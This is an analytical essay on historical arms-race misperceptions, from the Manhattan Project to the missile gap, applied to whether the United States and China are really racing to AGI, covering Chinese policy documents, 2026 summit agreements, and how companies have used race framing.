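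The Soviet biological weapons programme involved mistakes on both sides. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was giving up its biological weapons, which it then destroyed. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, so anyone who trusted its signature was badly wrong. Yet Belfield writes that Soviet leaders broke the treaty at least partly because they assumed that the Americans were ahead and would cheat too. American disarmament, though real and public, had not persuaded them. The Soviet programme also created scientists and officials whose jobs depended on it, and who had reason to sustain the suspicion.

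### Team B

The argument over American forecasts peaked in 1976, when George Bush, then director of the CIA, asked ten outside experts to review the agency's work on Soviet power and intentions. The group, known as Team B, was led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, and included Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense. Its members were chosen for their tough view of the Soviet Union. Team B concluded that Moscow was moving ahead in military strength and preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. It cited a large Soviet civil defense programme and new CIA figures on military spending.

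An article in The New York Review of Books attacked these conclusions in November 1980. The CIA had raised its estimate of the share of the Soviet economy devoted to defence from 6–8% to 11–13% because it had discovered that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than it had assumed. If a tank took two units of Soviet output to build instead of one, the Soviet Union was devoting more of its economy to the same number of tanks. Most members of Congress nevertheless came to believe that the Soviet Union had doubled its defence spending during the 1970s. The CIA later estimated that Soviet military activity had grown by about 3% a year in that decade.

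The article also criticised a later CIA finding that Soviet defence cost 50% more than American defence. Ronald Reagan was using this finding in his presidential campaign. The CIA had priced the 4.4 million members of the Soviet armed forces at American rates of pay, but most were conscripts who earned about a fifth as much. At their real pay, they would have cost roughly as much as 900,000 American troops.

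These criticisms of the spending estimates are convincing, but they don't settle what Soviet leaders wanted. A government that spends 12% of its economy on arms instead of 7% might be more determined than its rivals supposed, even if it gets no more weapons for the money. The article conceded that the Soviet Union had steadily built up its forces and would soon be able to threaten American land-based missiles. Harold Brown, then defense secretary, thought that Soviet civil defense could not save the country's cities, but that some Soviet leaders seemed to take the possibility of winning a nuclear war seriously. The article replied that Soviet generals wrote about winning because generals everywhere do, and that American planners also held war games that ended in victory.

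Jervis judged that a few years before Team B, the Nixon administration's pessimistic view of Soviet capabilities and intentions had been inaccurate. The article in The New York Review of Books argued for one side and called for new arms talks, so it is not a neutral verdict on Team B. A fair verdict would assess the panel's claims about weapons separately from its claims about motives, since the panel could have been right about one and wrong about the other.

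### When to reassure and when to stand firm

A state that misjudges its rival's motives may adopt the opposite of the policy it needs. In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis set out two models of how hostility grows. In the spiral model, the two states are caught in a security dilemma, and a state can ease the hostility by reassuring its rival. In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand and watches for weakness. Concessions encourage it, so the other state should show that it is strong and willing to fight.

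| | The rival arms out of fear | The rival wants to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| **Reassure it** | It has less reason to arm | It sees weakness and asks for more |
| **Stand firm** | It feels threatened and arms faster | It may hold back |

Jervis later applied the distinction to Iran and North Korea. If they wanted nuclear weapons mainly for protection against the United States, American threats would make them want the weapons more. But he warned that many conflicts do not fit either model. Japan in the 1930s wanted to feel secure, and thought it could do so only by controlling its neighbours' raw materials. Even in hindsight, Jervis found it hard to see how the West could have made Japan feel secure.

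Jervis changed his mind about the Cold War several times. He came to think that Soviet leaders would have tried to expand their influence whenever they saw an opportunity, so friendlier American policies might have brought only a temporary thaw. He also doubted that tougher policies would have ended the conflict sooner.

The Soviet missile buildup of the 1960s fits both models. Soviet leaders may have been frightened by the American lead, which American officials made public in October 1961, or they may have wanted a large force all along and finally had a missile worth building. The number of launchers is consistent with either motive. Jervis also raised the possibility that states react more to pressures at home than to each other, in which case neither reassurance nor firmness would make much difference. This seems plausible because the United States kept building ICBMs after the missile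 gap had disappeared.

Knowing a rival's general aims, even hostile ones, is also not enough to tell whether it is racing to build a particular weapon. Hitler fits the deterrence model as well as any leader in history, but he had no serious atomic bomb programme. The Air Force may have been right that Soviet leaders wanted superiority, but in September 1961 it still overestimated the number of Soviet missiles by a factor of more than ten.

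Charles Glaser's idea of "suboptimal arming" helps distinguish a mistaken race from a bad policy. Arming is suboptimal when a state's decision to build up "is poorly matched to its security environment", a phrase quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*. According to the same article, some mistaken buildups are not suboptimal. A state that overestimates its rival may still need the weapons for another reason. Arming may also be suboptimal when a state understands its rival perfectly but buys too many weapons because its generals or arms companies want them.

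The Manhattan Project is hard to classify because it depends on whether we judge the project by what was true or by what anyone could have known at the time. In 1942 the Americans had good reason to fear a German bomb. By the end of 1944 they had little, so continuing needed a different justification, such as the war with Japan. Satellite evidence likewise undermined the claim of a missile gap. After September 1961, American leaders could no longer justify more missiles by pointing to a Soviet lead, but they could still argue that they needed enough for some to survive an attack, or that the Soviet Union would build more later, as it did.

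### How often such fears are wrong

One reader of Belfield's essay objected that he was judging with hindsight, and that it was right to build the bomb first if there was any real chance of Hitler alone having it. For example, if a Nazi monopoly would have been 50 times as bad as an unnecessary project, the project was worthwhile as long as it reduced the chance of that monopoly by more than two percentage points. Belfield agreed that the scientists were arguably right at the time. He replied that accurate information would have been very valuable in 1942 and 1957, and that it made strikingly little difference when it arrived.

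The other objection was that Belfield built his case on two supporting stories and mentioned opposite cases only in passing. Suppose that governments feared 20 races over a century and were wrong about four of them. A writer looking for mistaken races would find those four, and a reader who knew only about them would conclude that such fears are always wrong, when the real error rate would be 20%. Races that governments correctly anticipated make less memorable stories. Belfield suggested one possible example, the competition to build Dreadnought battleships in the early 1900s.

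He conceded that his essay would be plainly inadequate as an estimate of how often people are wrong, and said he had meant it as a cautionary tale. He also listed other mistaken fears, including the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s. American analysts expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviet Union had only 30 M-4 bombers in 1956 and never built more than 93. But a longer list has the same weakness if its author chose the cases because they were mistakes. The cases also aren't independent, since many of the same agencies worried about Soviet bombers and then about Soviet missiles.

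A better sample would include every forecast a government made, regardless of what happened afterwards. The American missile estimates come close to this, because analysts recorded them before they knew the answer. The estimates were far too high around 1960 and, if Wohlstetter was right, generally too low for much of the following decade. Averaging the two periods might make the analysts look quite accurate, even though they were badly wrong in both. The first mistake may also have contributed to the second, because analysts embarrassed by predicting too many missiles might have been slow to predict later increases.

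Capable people with access to secret intelligence can be wrong for years about whether a rival is racing. In past races, they were most often wrong about what the rival had decided to do. Such decisions are harder to detect than launch sites and can change from one year to the next. Even correcting the mistake may not stop the programme. Only one scientist left Los Alamos when the German threat disappeared, and the United States kept building missiles after 1961.

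Grace's suspicion about useful false beliefs has less support. Compton assumed that the Germans saw the prospects of a bomb as clearly as he did, and the Air Force expected Soviet leaders to pursue superiority because they wanted it. Neither argued that the enemy would underestimate a danger to itself, perhaps because few people in these cases thought that merely building the weapon could destroy its builder. The possibility of igniting the atmosphere was an exception, but these accounts don't suggest that the Allies expected German scientists to ignore it.

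## Whether the AI race between the United States and China is misperceived

Historians could eventually compare American fears about Soviet missiles with what the Soviet Union had built. Nobody can yet do the same for Chinese AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that Beijing's internal policy debates are so opaque that scholars have to infer its intentions from public messages and successive versions of its rules. American politicians still speak of the race as settled fact. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said "America has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China".

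People who say that China is racing to AGI usually run four claims together:

1. Chinese companies compete at the frontier of AI.
2. The Chinese state is racing to build AGI.
3. Chinese leaders think AGI would bring lasting dominance.
4. Chinese leaders discount the danger.

Any of these could be true without the others. A company might build an excellent model just to sell it, in a country whose government cares mainly about factories. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* observes that advocates of racing seldom argue that it would be worthwhile even if it provoked China. They more often argue that China would race whatever the United States did. That is a claim about what the Chinese government wants, and good Chinese models are not enough to establish it.

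### Chinese companies at the frontier

Chinese companies do compete close to the frontier. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that DeepSeek's V3, released in late 2024, had matched the performance of leading Western models. They added that newer models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had set the global standard for open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, and that Chinese success had already led American companies, including OpenAI, to change their decisions about open models.

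The gap used to be much wider. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (July 2024) described most Chinese language models as lagging "quite a bit" behind. Its example of progress was Moonshot's Kimi model, which under certain conditions could match GPT-4, then more than a year old. China had no shortage of talent. In 2022, 26% of the world's top AI researchers came from China and 28% from the United States, though many of the Chinese researchers work abroad.

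Some of these companies also want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has said publicly that this is his company's goal, as the writer Johanna Costigan notes in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of comments by specialists. At least one leading Chinese laboratory therefore shares this goal with its American competitors, whether or not the Chinese government does.

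A company can stay close behind a rival without being able to take the lead. In April 2026, the *China Bulletin* (2026) of the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, relayed accusations that Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai had relied on large-scale distillation, or training a model on the answers of a better one. If the accusations are true, Chinese progress depends partly on what American companies release, and nobody knows how fast the Chinese companies would progress on their own. Suppose a Chinese laboratory takes three months to match any model it can copy, and an American company keeps its best model private for a year. The laboratory might then need 15 months to match that model, although benchmarks would show a gap of only three months.

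For the same reason, nobody can assume that Chinese laboratories would keep up their present pace if American ones stopped. The Chinese laboratories have shown that they can follow closely and build good models cheaply, but not yet that they could reach AGI first.

### Whether the Chinese state is racing to AGI

Ó hÉigeartaigh is the best-known sceptic. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, he concluded in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage arguing that a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win". On this view, the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

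Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke reported in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was near. The advisers thought current methods were a promising step towards it but probably not enough. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and it was unclear whether they considered it desirable. The leaders wanted AI to help the economy move away from cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a large investment in anything like the Manhattan Project.

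Their argument is about the government's aims, but a government can speed up a technology's development without aiming at AGI. In Grace's Trojan horse analogy, a city that collected wooden horses for firewood would not be trying to win anything, but it might still let in enemy agents. If China builds chips, power stations and data centres to modernise its factories, its AI companies can use them too.

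#### What the official plans contain

China's main AI policy is the AI+ Initiative, which aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. The government issued guidance for it in the summer of 2025. *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), by the consultancy Trivium China, calls the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, so the 2025 guidance evidently did not mention it.

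China's *15th Five Year Plan* briefly mentions general AI. In Euclera's English translation, the government promises to encourage several kinds of AI "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Costigan points out that the Chinese term suggests a tool with many uses, while American definitions usually compare a system with human intelligence. The annual work report published at about the same time didn't mention AGI, and Costigan concluded that officials thought it worth researching over several years but not urgent enough for a one-year plan.

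She also thought this phrase was as close as the plan came to mentioning AGI. But in Euclera's translation, the plan's brain science projects include one to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". "Build" is a stronger verb than "explore". Still, the project shares its entry with treatments for brain disease, which suggests that it isn't the government's most urgent goal.

The state's plan provides for some pooling of computing power, through a single national network of computing centres. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, explained that the network is meant to send work to centres with spare capacity. Local governments had built data centres to meet targets, often without checking whether anyone needed them, and American export controls had made good chips scarce. Pooling of this kind is a way to reduce waste, but it does not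 give one laboratory most of the country's chips.

A rough calculation suggests how much faster China could train a new model by concentrating its computing capacity on one project. At the end of June 2026, China had 2,185 exaflops of computing capacity for AI, or about 2 × 10²¹ operations per second, according to Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026). Suppose that training the model takes 10²⁷ operations and that the chips run at 40% of their full speed. A project with 5% of the national capacity would need nearly nine months, while one with half of it would need less than four weeks. In practice, chips scattered across the country could not easily train one model together, so a government that wanted to move quickly would want to concentrate them. The closest the plan comes to this is a promise of feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters.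 What those studies lead to is worth watching, but they do not amount to a crash programme.

Newer documents have much the same emphasis. In October 2026 the industry ministry issued a plan to put AI development platforms into more than 20,000 large software companies by 2028, as *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026) reports. In November three agencies published a plan for networks that support AI applications, according to *How China Is Building an 'Intelligent Internet,' Writing Global AI Rules* (2026). Both plans also include measures that would be useful to an AGI project. The first promotes better AI programming tools, which can speed up AI research, and the second calls for faster links between computing centres.

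#### The case that the race is real

In a paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and another between two superpowers, slowed only by financial and physical limits. His claim is about how the competitors behave, so it could be right even if neither government is aiming at AGI in particular.

The language of China's Five-Year Plan is urgent. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan, and found the plan strikingly similar to the American government's AI plan. Chinese officials wrote of winning "the strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition" and repeatedly called for work to "accelerate". MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reported a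 pledge to use "extraordinary measures" and a new confidence among Chinese policymakers, who five years earlier had talked mostly about catching up.

The extraordinary measures may have less to do with AI than that suggests. In what seems to be the same passage in Euclera's translation, the government promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI is not on the list. China depends on foreign suppliers in most of these industries, so a government worried about sanctions would also choose them. But advanced AI needs chips more than almost anything else, and a breakthrough in chips would remove the main obstacle to a Chinese AGI project.

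The state and its companies are also hard to separate. Charles Sun of Yale describes a finance ministry proposal to give domestic products a 20% price advantage when government bodies choose suppliers. Some data centres that use Chinese chips reportedly pay as little as half the usual price for power. Sun thinks the state makes it profitable for companies to do what it wants, rather than telling them which models to build. An official who wanted AGI could presumably use the same incentives to promote it, and might not need a state-run programme like the Manhattan Project.

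#### How far to trust a plan

Official plans are imperfect evidence because governments can hide their aims, as the Soviet Union did when it hid its biological weapons programme. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that AI does not yet involve the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. But *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States.

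Chinese plans can also be too modest without hiding anything. Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University points out that China tends to promise little on clean energy and deliver a great deal. It added 55 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2021 and 315 gigawatts in 2025, far more than the plan for those years suggested. Similarly, the plan that mentioned AI six times covered the years in which Chinese companies nearly caught up.

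A modest plan should therefore reduce suspicion somewhat, but not end it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that China is secretly racing to AGI. If a racing government would publish such a plan 50% of the time, and a non-racing government 90% of the time, the observer should lower that estimate to about 27%.

The available evidence suggests that China's government is rushing to spread AI through its economy and to make its own chips, but treats AGI as one research topic among many. That could change quickly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold. In 2024 the U.S. commission that publishes the *China Bulletin* recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, which would give Chinese planners who read it a reason to want their own.

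### Whether Chinese leaders expect lasting dominance

Leaders who expected AGI to give them permanent power over their rivals would have a strong reason to build it first. There is much less evidence about whether China's leaders believe this than about China's companies or plans. Ó hÉigeartaigh relies mostly on the lack of evidence that they do. The passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* says that people promote the stronger versions of the race story almost exclusively in the West, and that Chinese discussion of AI differs in important respects.

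Chinese leaders do want AI to bring them advantages. In the Five-Year Plan, they aim for "a dominant position of technological development" and promise to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications". The second phrase is more revealing because it refers to gaining an advantage by using AI rather than by inventing AGI. They also want a stronger military. According to the defence publisher Janes, the plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, with more AI, more autonomous systems and better networks. Better drones would worry China's neighbours and the United States, but military leaders can want them without believing that one invention will permanently decide the contest.

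American leaders have come much closer than Chinese leaders to stating the belief they attribute to China. The US government's AI plan calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and President Trump has written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" These may be slogans rather than considered forecasts, but they are explicit, whereas the Chinese view has to be inferred from half a sentence about research pathways. Americans who often hear such statements from their own leaders may find it natural to assume that officials in Beijing think the same way, just as Arthur Compton assumed that German physicists had reached his own conclusions about the bomb.

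What Chinese leaders expect from AGI affects how much danger would deter them from racing. In the model from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, suppose they consider doom nine times as bad as an ordinary industrial success is good. If they expect AGI to be such a success, they should prefer mutual restraint once the probability of doom is above 10%. If they expect it to bring lasting dominance, and value that nine times as highly as an ordinary success, they should prefer restraint only above 50%. An American who wrongly attributes the second belief to them will greatly overestimate how hard they are to deter.

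Some arguments for an American lead do not depend on what Chinese leaders now believe. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would give the United States time to make its systems safe, and that it could then negotiate safety rules from a position of strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, alongside this argument. If AGI could give one country lasting dominance, China might gain that dominance without having planned to, and people who dislike its form of government would still have reason to worry. But they would be preparing for a danger that may arise later, so they could use some of the lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner suggested.

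No public document shows that Chinese leaders expect AGI to bring lasting dominance, or that they have considered the idea and rejected it. If they did expect it, they would have good reason to keep quiet.

### Whether Chinese leaders discount the danger

According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, American policymakers often hear that China has little intention of regulating AI and hardly discusses its risks. They wrote that companies use these claims to argue against regulation at home, by saying that any American delay could lead to disaster from an unsafe Chinese AGI. This is close to what Grace suspected, but the people who make the argument may simply have a low opinion of China's government or be trying to sell a product.

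At least one American-style guess about Chinese beliefs is the opposite of Grace's pattern, because it attributes to a rival a false belief that would make it race less. The online post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* noted that AGI got less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, and concluded that the officials who wrote it probably didn't understand how important AGI was. Officials who underestimated AGI in that way would be slower to build it.

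Chinese leaders have at least heard about the danger of losing control of AI. On 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping told Trump that their countries should work together to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Some Chinese scientists have been more specific. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* cites a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues among expert warnings about AI that escapes human control. Three co-authors of the 2024 paper, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan, work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They are prominent and chose to sign a warning, so their views may not be typical of Chinese researchers.

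Xi had nothing to lose by making the remark, even if he thought the danger remote. A call for caution also benefits the trailing country most if the leading country heeds it. His remark shows at least some awareness of the problem, but not whether he puts the chance of disaster at 1% or 30%, or how much growth he would give up to reduce it.

Rules are better evidence, because they place some burdens on Chinese companies. By August 2026 China had drawn up nearly 200 AI standards and was organising ethics reviews in several cities, according to Xinhua. In the Five-Year Plan, the government promises stronger security assessments and a system for managing risks throughout an AI product's life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It also calls for more research on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its answers. With government support, Chinese experts launched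 a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes in February 2025. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, the State Council had been working on a general AI law since mid-2023.

Many of these rules were written for more familiar problems, so a company can obey them and still build a system it cannot control. The plan's examples of these problems are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. Chinese rules also require models to censor sensitive political topics.

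China's usual way of regulating may also be poorly suited to this danger. Angela Zhang of the University of Southern California describes "trigger-based regulation", in which officials let companies go ahead and step in quickly once a concrete risk appears. China regulated its internet companies this way and now does much the same with generative AI. The method makes sense for problems that can be fixed afterwards, but officials would act too late if the first clear sign of trouble were a catastrophe. Chinese support for open models raises a similar difficulty, because a company cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

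China therefore does not ignore the risks of AI, though its leaders may underestimate the risk of AGI in particular. Most of their advisers reportedly thought AGI was a long way off, and people seldom spend much on preventing a disaster they don't expect for decades. But the same belief gives Chinese leaders less reason to race, so an American who accepts the advisers' doubts as evidence of complacency should also accept them as evidence against a crash programme.

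American leaders look no more cautious. At the November summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that his administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would share human aims. A Chinese official who compared the two presidents' public statements could reasonably decide that the Americans were the ones discounting the danger. If both governments believe their rival takes the danger less seriously, both can use that belief as an excuse to hurry.

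### Official talks in late 2026

The two governments have begun to discuss these risks directly. When Xi visited the White House in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said another exchange would take place by November, while China's State Council called them an "AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would be in November.

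Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had proposed replacing it with "super intelligence". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese statement, however, kept the old one. The American term could mislead readers who know the usual meaning of "superintelligence", but it only renames AI and is no evidence that either leader expects machines far beyond human ability.

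US treasury secretary Scott Bessent explained the plans in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, and he wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. In September, however, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

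Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time that year. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

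These agreements show that the two governments can cooperate on AI while competing, which counts against the idea that talks are pointless. They are weaker evidence about whether either government would slow down, because they don't require either to do so. A government determined to reach AGI first could sign all of them, and might want a warning when its rival's system went wrong.

Meanwhile the United States continued to compete, tightening its limits on exports of advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new limits would strain relations. Washington had earlier loosened other limits, allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* took this as a sign that the American government had not consistently been racing either.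 Chinese officials also face a rival whose aims are unclear and changeable.

If the Chinese government is not racing to AGI, the United States has a good reason to negotiate, since Beijing would give up little by agreeing to hold its companies back. But that alone doesn't make it safe for the United States to stop unilaterally. Suppose an American official sees a 30% chance that Beijing is secretly racing and, if it isn't, a 20% chance that a Chinese company will build AGI anyway. The total chance that someone in China builds it is 44%. In Grace's game with a 50% chance of doom, the official should hold back only if that figure is below 20%. If the official trusted a promise by Beijing to control its companies, the figure would fall to 30%, and inspections would have to bring it below 20%.

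## Why the race framing lasts

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI companies should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. When a reporter put the idea to President Trump the next day, he replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported that his allies dismissed the warnings as overblown or self-serving. Amodei and Altman had both spent years telling officials that America had to stay ahead of its adversaries, and the president kept the race framing even after they asked for a slower pace.

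### A picture anyone can follow

A race is easier to explain than a stag hunt. It has runners, a winner and one obvious strategy, which is to go faster. Explaining a stag hunt takes a fable or a table of payoffs, and a politician who tried it in a speech would probably lose the audience's attention.

Calling a problem a "race" may not make it feel more urgent. In a study published in 2017 and described in The Conversation's *Communicating climate change*, the psychologists Stephen Flusberg, Teenie Matlock and Paul Thibodeau asked 3,000 Americans to read a short fictional news article. Each person read about a war against climate change, a race against it, or simply the issue of climate change. Readers of the war version saw more urgency and risk than readers of the race version, and were more willing to change their behaviour. Readers of the plain version tended to fall in between, so the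 race version was, if anything, the least alarming of the three.

An AI race, however, has a human opponent, unlike a race against climate change. This makes it more like a war, and some of its promoters call it one. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War". Such language may affect people differently. *The climate battle in America* (Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz, 2025) found that war metaphors for climate change alarmed Republicans, but Democrats were more likely to act.

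GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an experiment about AI that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published in 2019. Every participant read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group then read an article in which a national security official urged the United States to invest heavily to stay ahead. A second group read Elon Musk's warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, and a third read a similar warning from Stephen Hawking that appealed to the good of all people. The official's message hardly changed anyone's views. But all the participants, including those who read no article, had already read that a race was beginning, so the result doesn't show that race talk has no effect. A test of the framing itself would give one group the same facts about Chinese AI without mentioning a race.

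Musk's warning was the only message with a clear effect. It reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%, though GovAI described the change as slight in its own summary. Hawking's warning about the same danger did not have this effect, so the result may be partly due to chance. The researchers tested three messages on two questions, making six comparisons. If the six were independent, at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance about a quarter of the time.

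Participants leaned slightly towards both investing more in military AI and working with China to avoid an arms race. Their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. Many Americans who read about a race evidently don't conclude that cooperation is impossible.

The race framing also lasts because people can disagree completely about who is winning and still agree that their country should hurry, either to catch up or to stay ahead. In June 2026, 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought the United States was, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Trump, by contrast, says the United States is ahead.

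### What companies gained from it

American fear of losing an AI race took hold in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research by its author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, describes how companies used that fear. The examples in the table come from it, except for Mark Zuckerberg's argument, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes from notes he prepared for a Senate hearing.

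| | What they wanted | What they said about China |
|---|---|---|
| **Sam Altman, 2017** | Billions in government funding for OpenAI | It had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" |
| **Mark Zuckerberg, 2018** | To keep Facebook in one piece | A break-up would strengthen Chinese companies |
| **Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, 2024** | To defeat a Californian bill requiring safety tests | The bill would "let China take the lead on AI" |
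| **OpenAI, 2025** | Faster building of data centres and looser copyright rules | It came up more than 30 times in one submission |
| **American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds, 2025** | To stop states passing their own AI laws | State laws would help it surge ahead |

An American official who looked into Altman's claim concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch". Zuckerberg's concern was fairly new. Two years before the hearing, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government.

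Defence contractors used the same argument to sell to the military. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and in 2022 Scale AI won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million. Palantir, whose chief executive gave similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Generals had their own reasons to want AI, so nobody can say how much of this money was due to the warnings.

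The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that, since the mid-2010s, people with an interest in the industry have used the idea of an arms race mainly to resist regulation. But companies have also used it against each other. In 2021, a national commission on AI chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt called for tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says that at about that time, officials' concern shifted from the misuse of advanced AI in general to China in particular. In October 2022, the Biden administration sharply restricted China's access to advanced chips.

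Anthropic wants these controls tightened because it fears what China could do if it built powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, sided with Nvidia and said winning meant the world using American technology instead of Chinese. Phenomenal World (2025) explains the shift partly by profit, since American technology companies had earned what they could from the controls and were looking for customers abroad.

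For Anthropic, then, the contest is about who builds powerful AI first, while for Sacks it is about market share. A country could win one and lose the other. Because people call both a race, the framing survived when American policy moved from withholding chips towards selling them.

Transformer also has an interest in the matter, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic. Even so, the article names Anthropic's chief executive among the promoters of the race story.

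#### The order that Trump postponed

On 21 May 2026, Trump called off the signing of an order that would have let the government examine powerful AI models before their release, a few hours before the ceremony was due to take place. *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026) quotes him as saying that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

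Trump cited the race when he declined to sign the AI executive order, but it may not have been his main reason. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). Other sources told Nextgov that several chief executives couldn't attend the signing (*White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026). According to Semafor, Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks persuaded the White House to drop the order, while OpenAI supported it. Kahn's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) also gives Sacks and Zuckerberg key roles. Musk denied any influence and said that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign.

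Twelve days later, Trump signed an order after all. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the order asks companies to voluntarily share new models with the government for up to 30 days before release. Axios reports that the version he rejected allowed up to 90 days. The shorter period may have eased his worry about the American lead. If it didn't, he set that worry aside within two weeks, which suggests that the race was a convenient reason for delay rather than a firm limit on what he would sign.

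### The price of voicing doubt

Officials who question the threat from China risk looking naive or disloyal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that once people equate leadership in AI with national security, going easy on companies becomes "the only patriotic option". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

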